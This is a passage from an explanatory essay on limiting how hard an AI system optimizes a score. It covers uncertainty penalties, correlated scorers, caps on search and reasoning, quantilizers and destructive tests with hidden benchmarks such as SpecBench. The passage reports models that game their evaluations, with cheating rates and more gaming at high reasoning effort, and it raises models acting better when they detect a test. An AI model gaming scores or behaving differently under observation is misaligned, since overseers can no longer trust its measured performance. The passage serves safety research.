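A system can also build in margin by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each predicted value. Suppose plan A has a predicted value of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and plan B has a predicted value of 14 with an uncertainty of 5. Without a penalty, the system chooses B. If it subtracts twice the uncertainty, A scores 8 and B scores 4, so it chooses A. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two extremes that such a rule has to fall between: taking no action, which is safe but useless, and trusting every prediction, which risks serious losses.

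The estimated uncertainty corresponds to the known scatter, and the smallest acceptable value after the penalty to the limit. To test the estimate, a developer has to compare predictions with real outcomes, including those of the unusual plans that an optimizer tends to select. A physical law helped with this check for the metal patterns that Xue and colleagues designed.

A missing requirement may produce no uncertainty. If five scoring programs had used the same visible tests to judge the false compiler, all five would have given it 97 percent, and their agreement would have made the penalty zero. Disagreement between the scores can reveal an error only if at least one program measures something the others leave out.

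A developer can also limit the search by allowing fewer attempts, less reasoning or a smaller set of actions. This makes the system less likely to find a flaw in the score, but the measured effects are modest. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions instead of one, average cheating rose from 33 to 38 percent, and honest success on the original tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, although half of these differences were within the margin of error. Two Claude models had their highest gaming rates, or tied for their highest, with no reasoning.

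Yudkowsky doubts that a limit on the whole system would be enough, because a single part that still maximizes something could produce an extreme result. For instance, a system that accepts any plan above a certain score might accept a plan to build another system that maximizes the score. A quantilizer may avoid this if its base distribution makes such a plan very unlikely.

A developer could set a limit on search using the equivalent of a destructive test, increasing the search step by step in a closed environment until the hidden score falls while the visible score keeps rising. The developer would then use much less search than that in practice. Hidden tests like those in SpecBench make this experiment possible, but the result might not apply to a different task. In SpecBench, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version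 had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000 lines. The measured breaking point would also be too high if the model detected the experiment and behaved better than it would in use.
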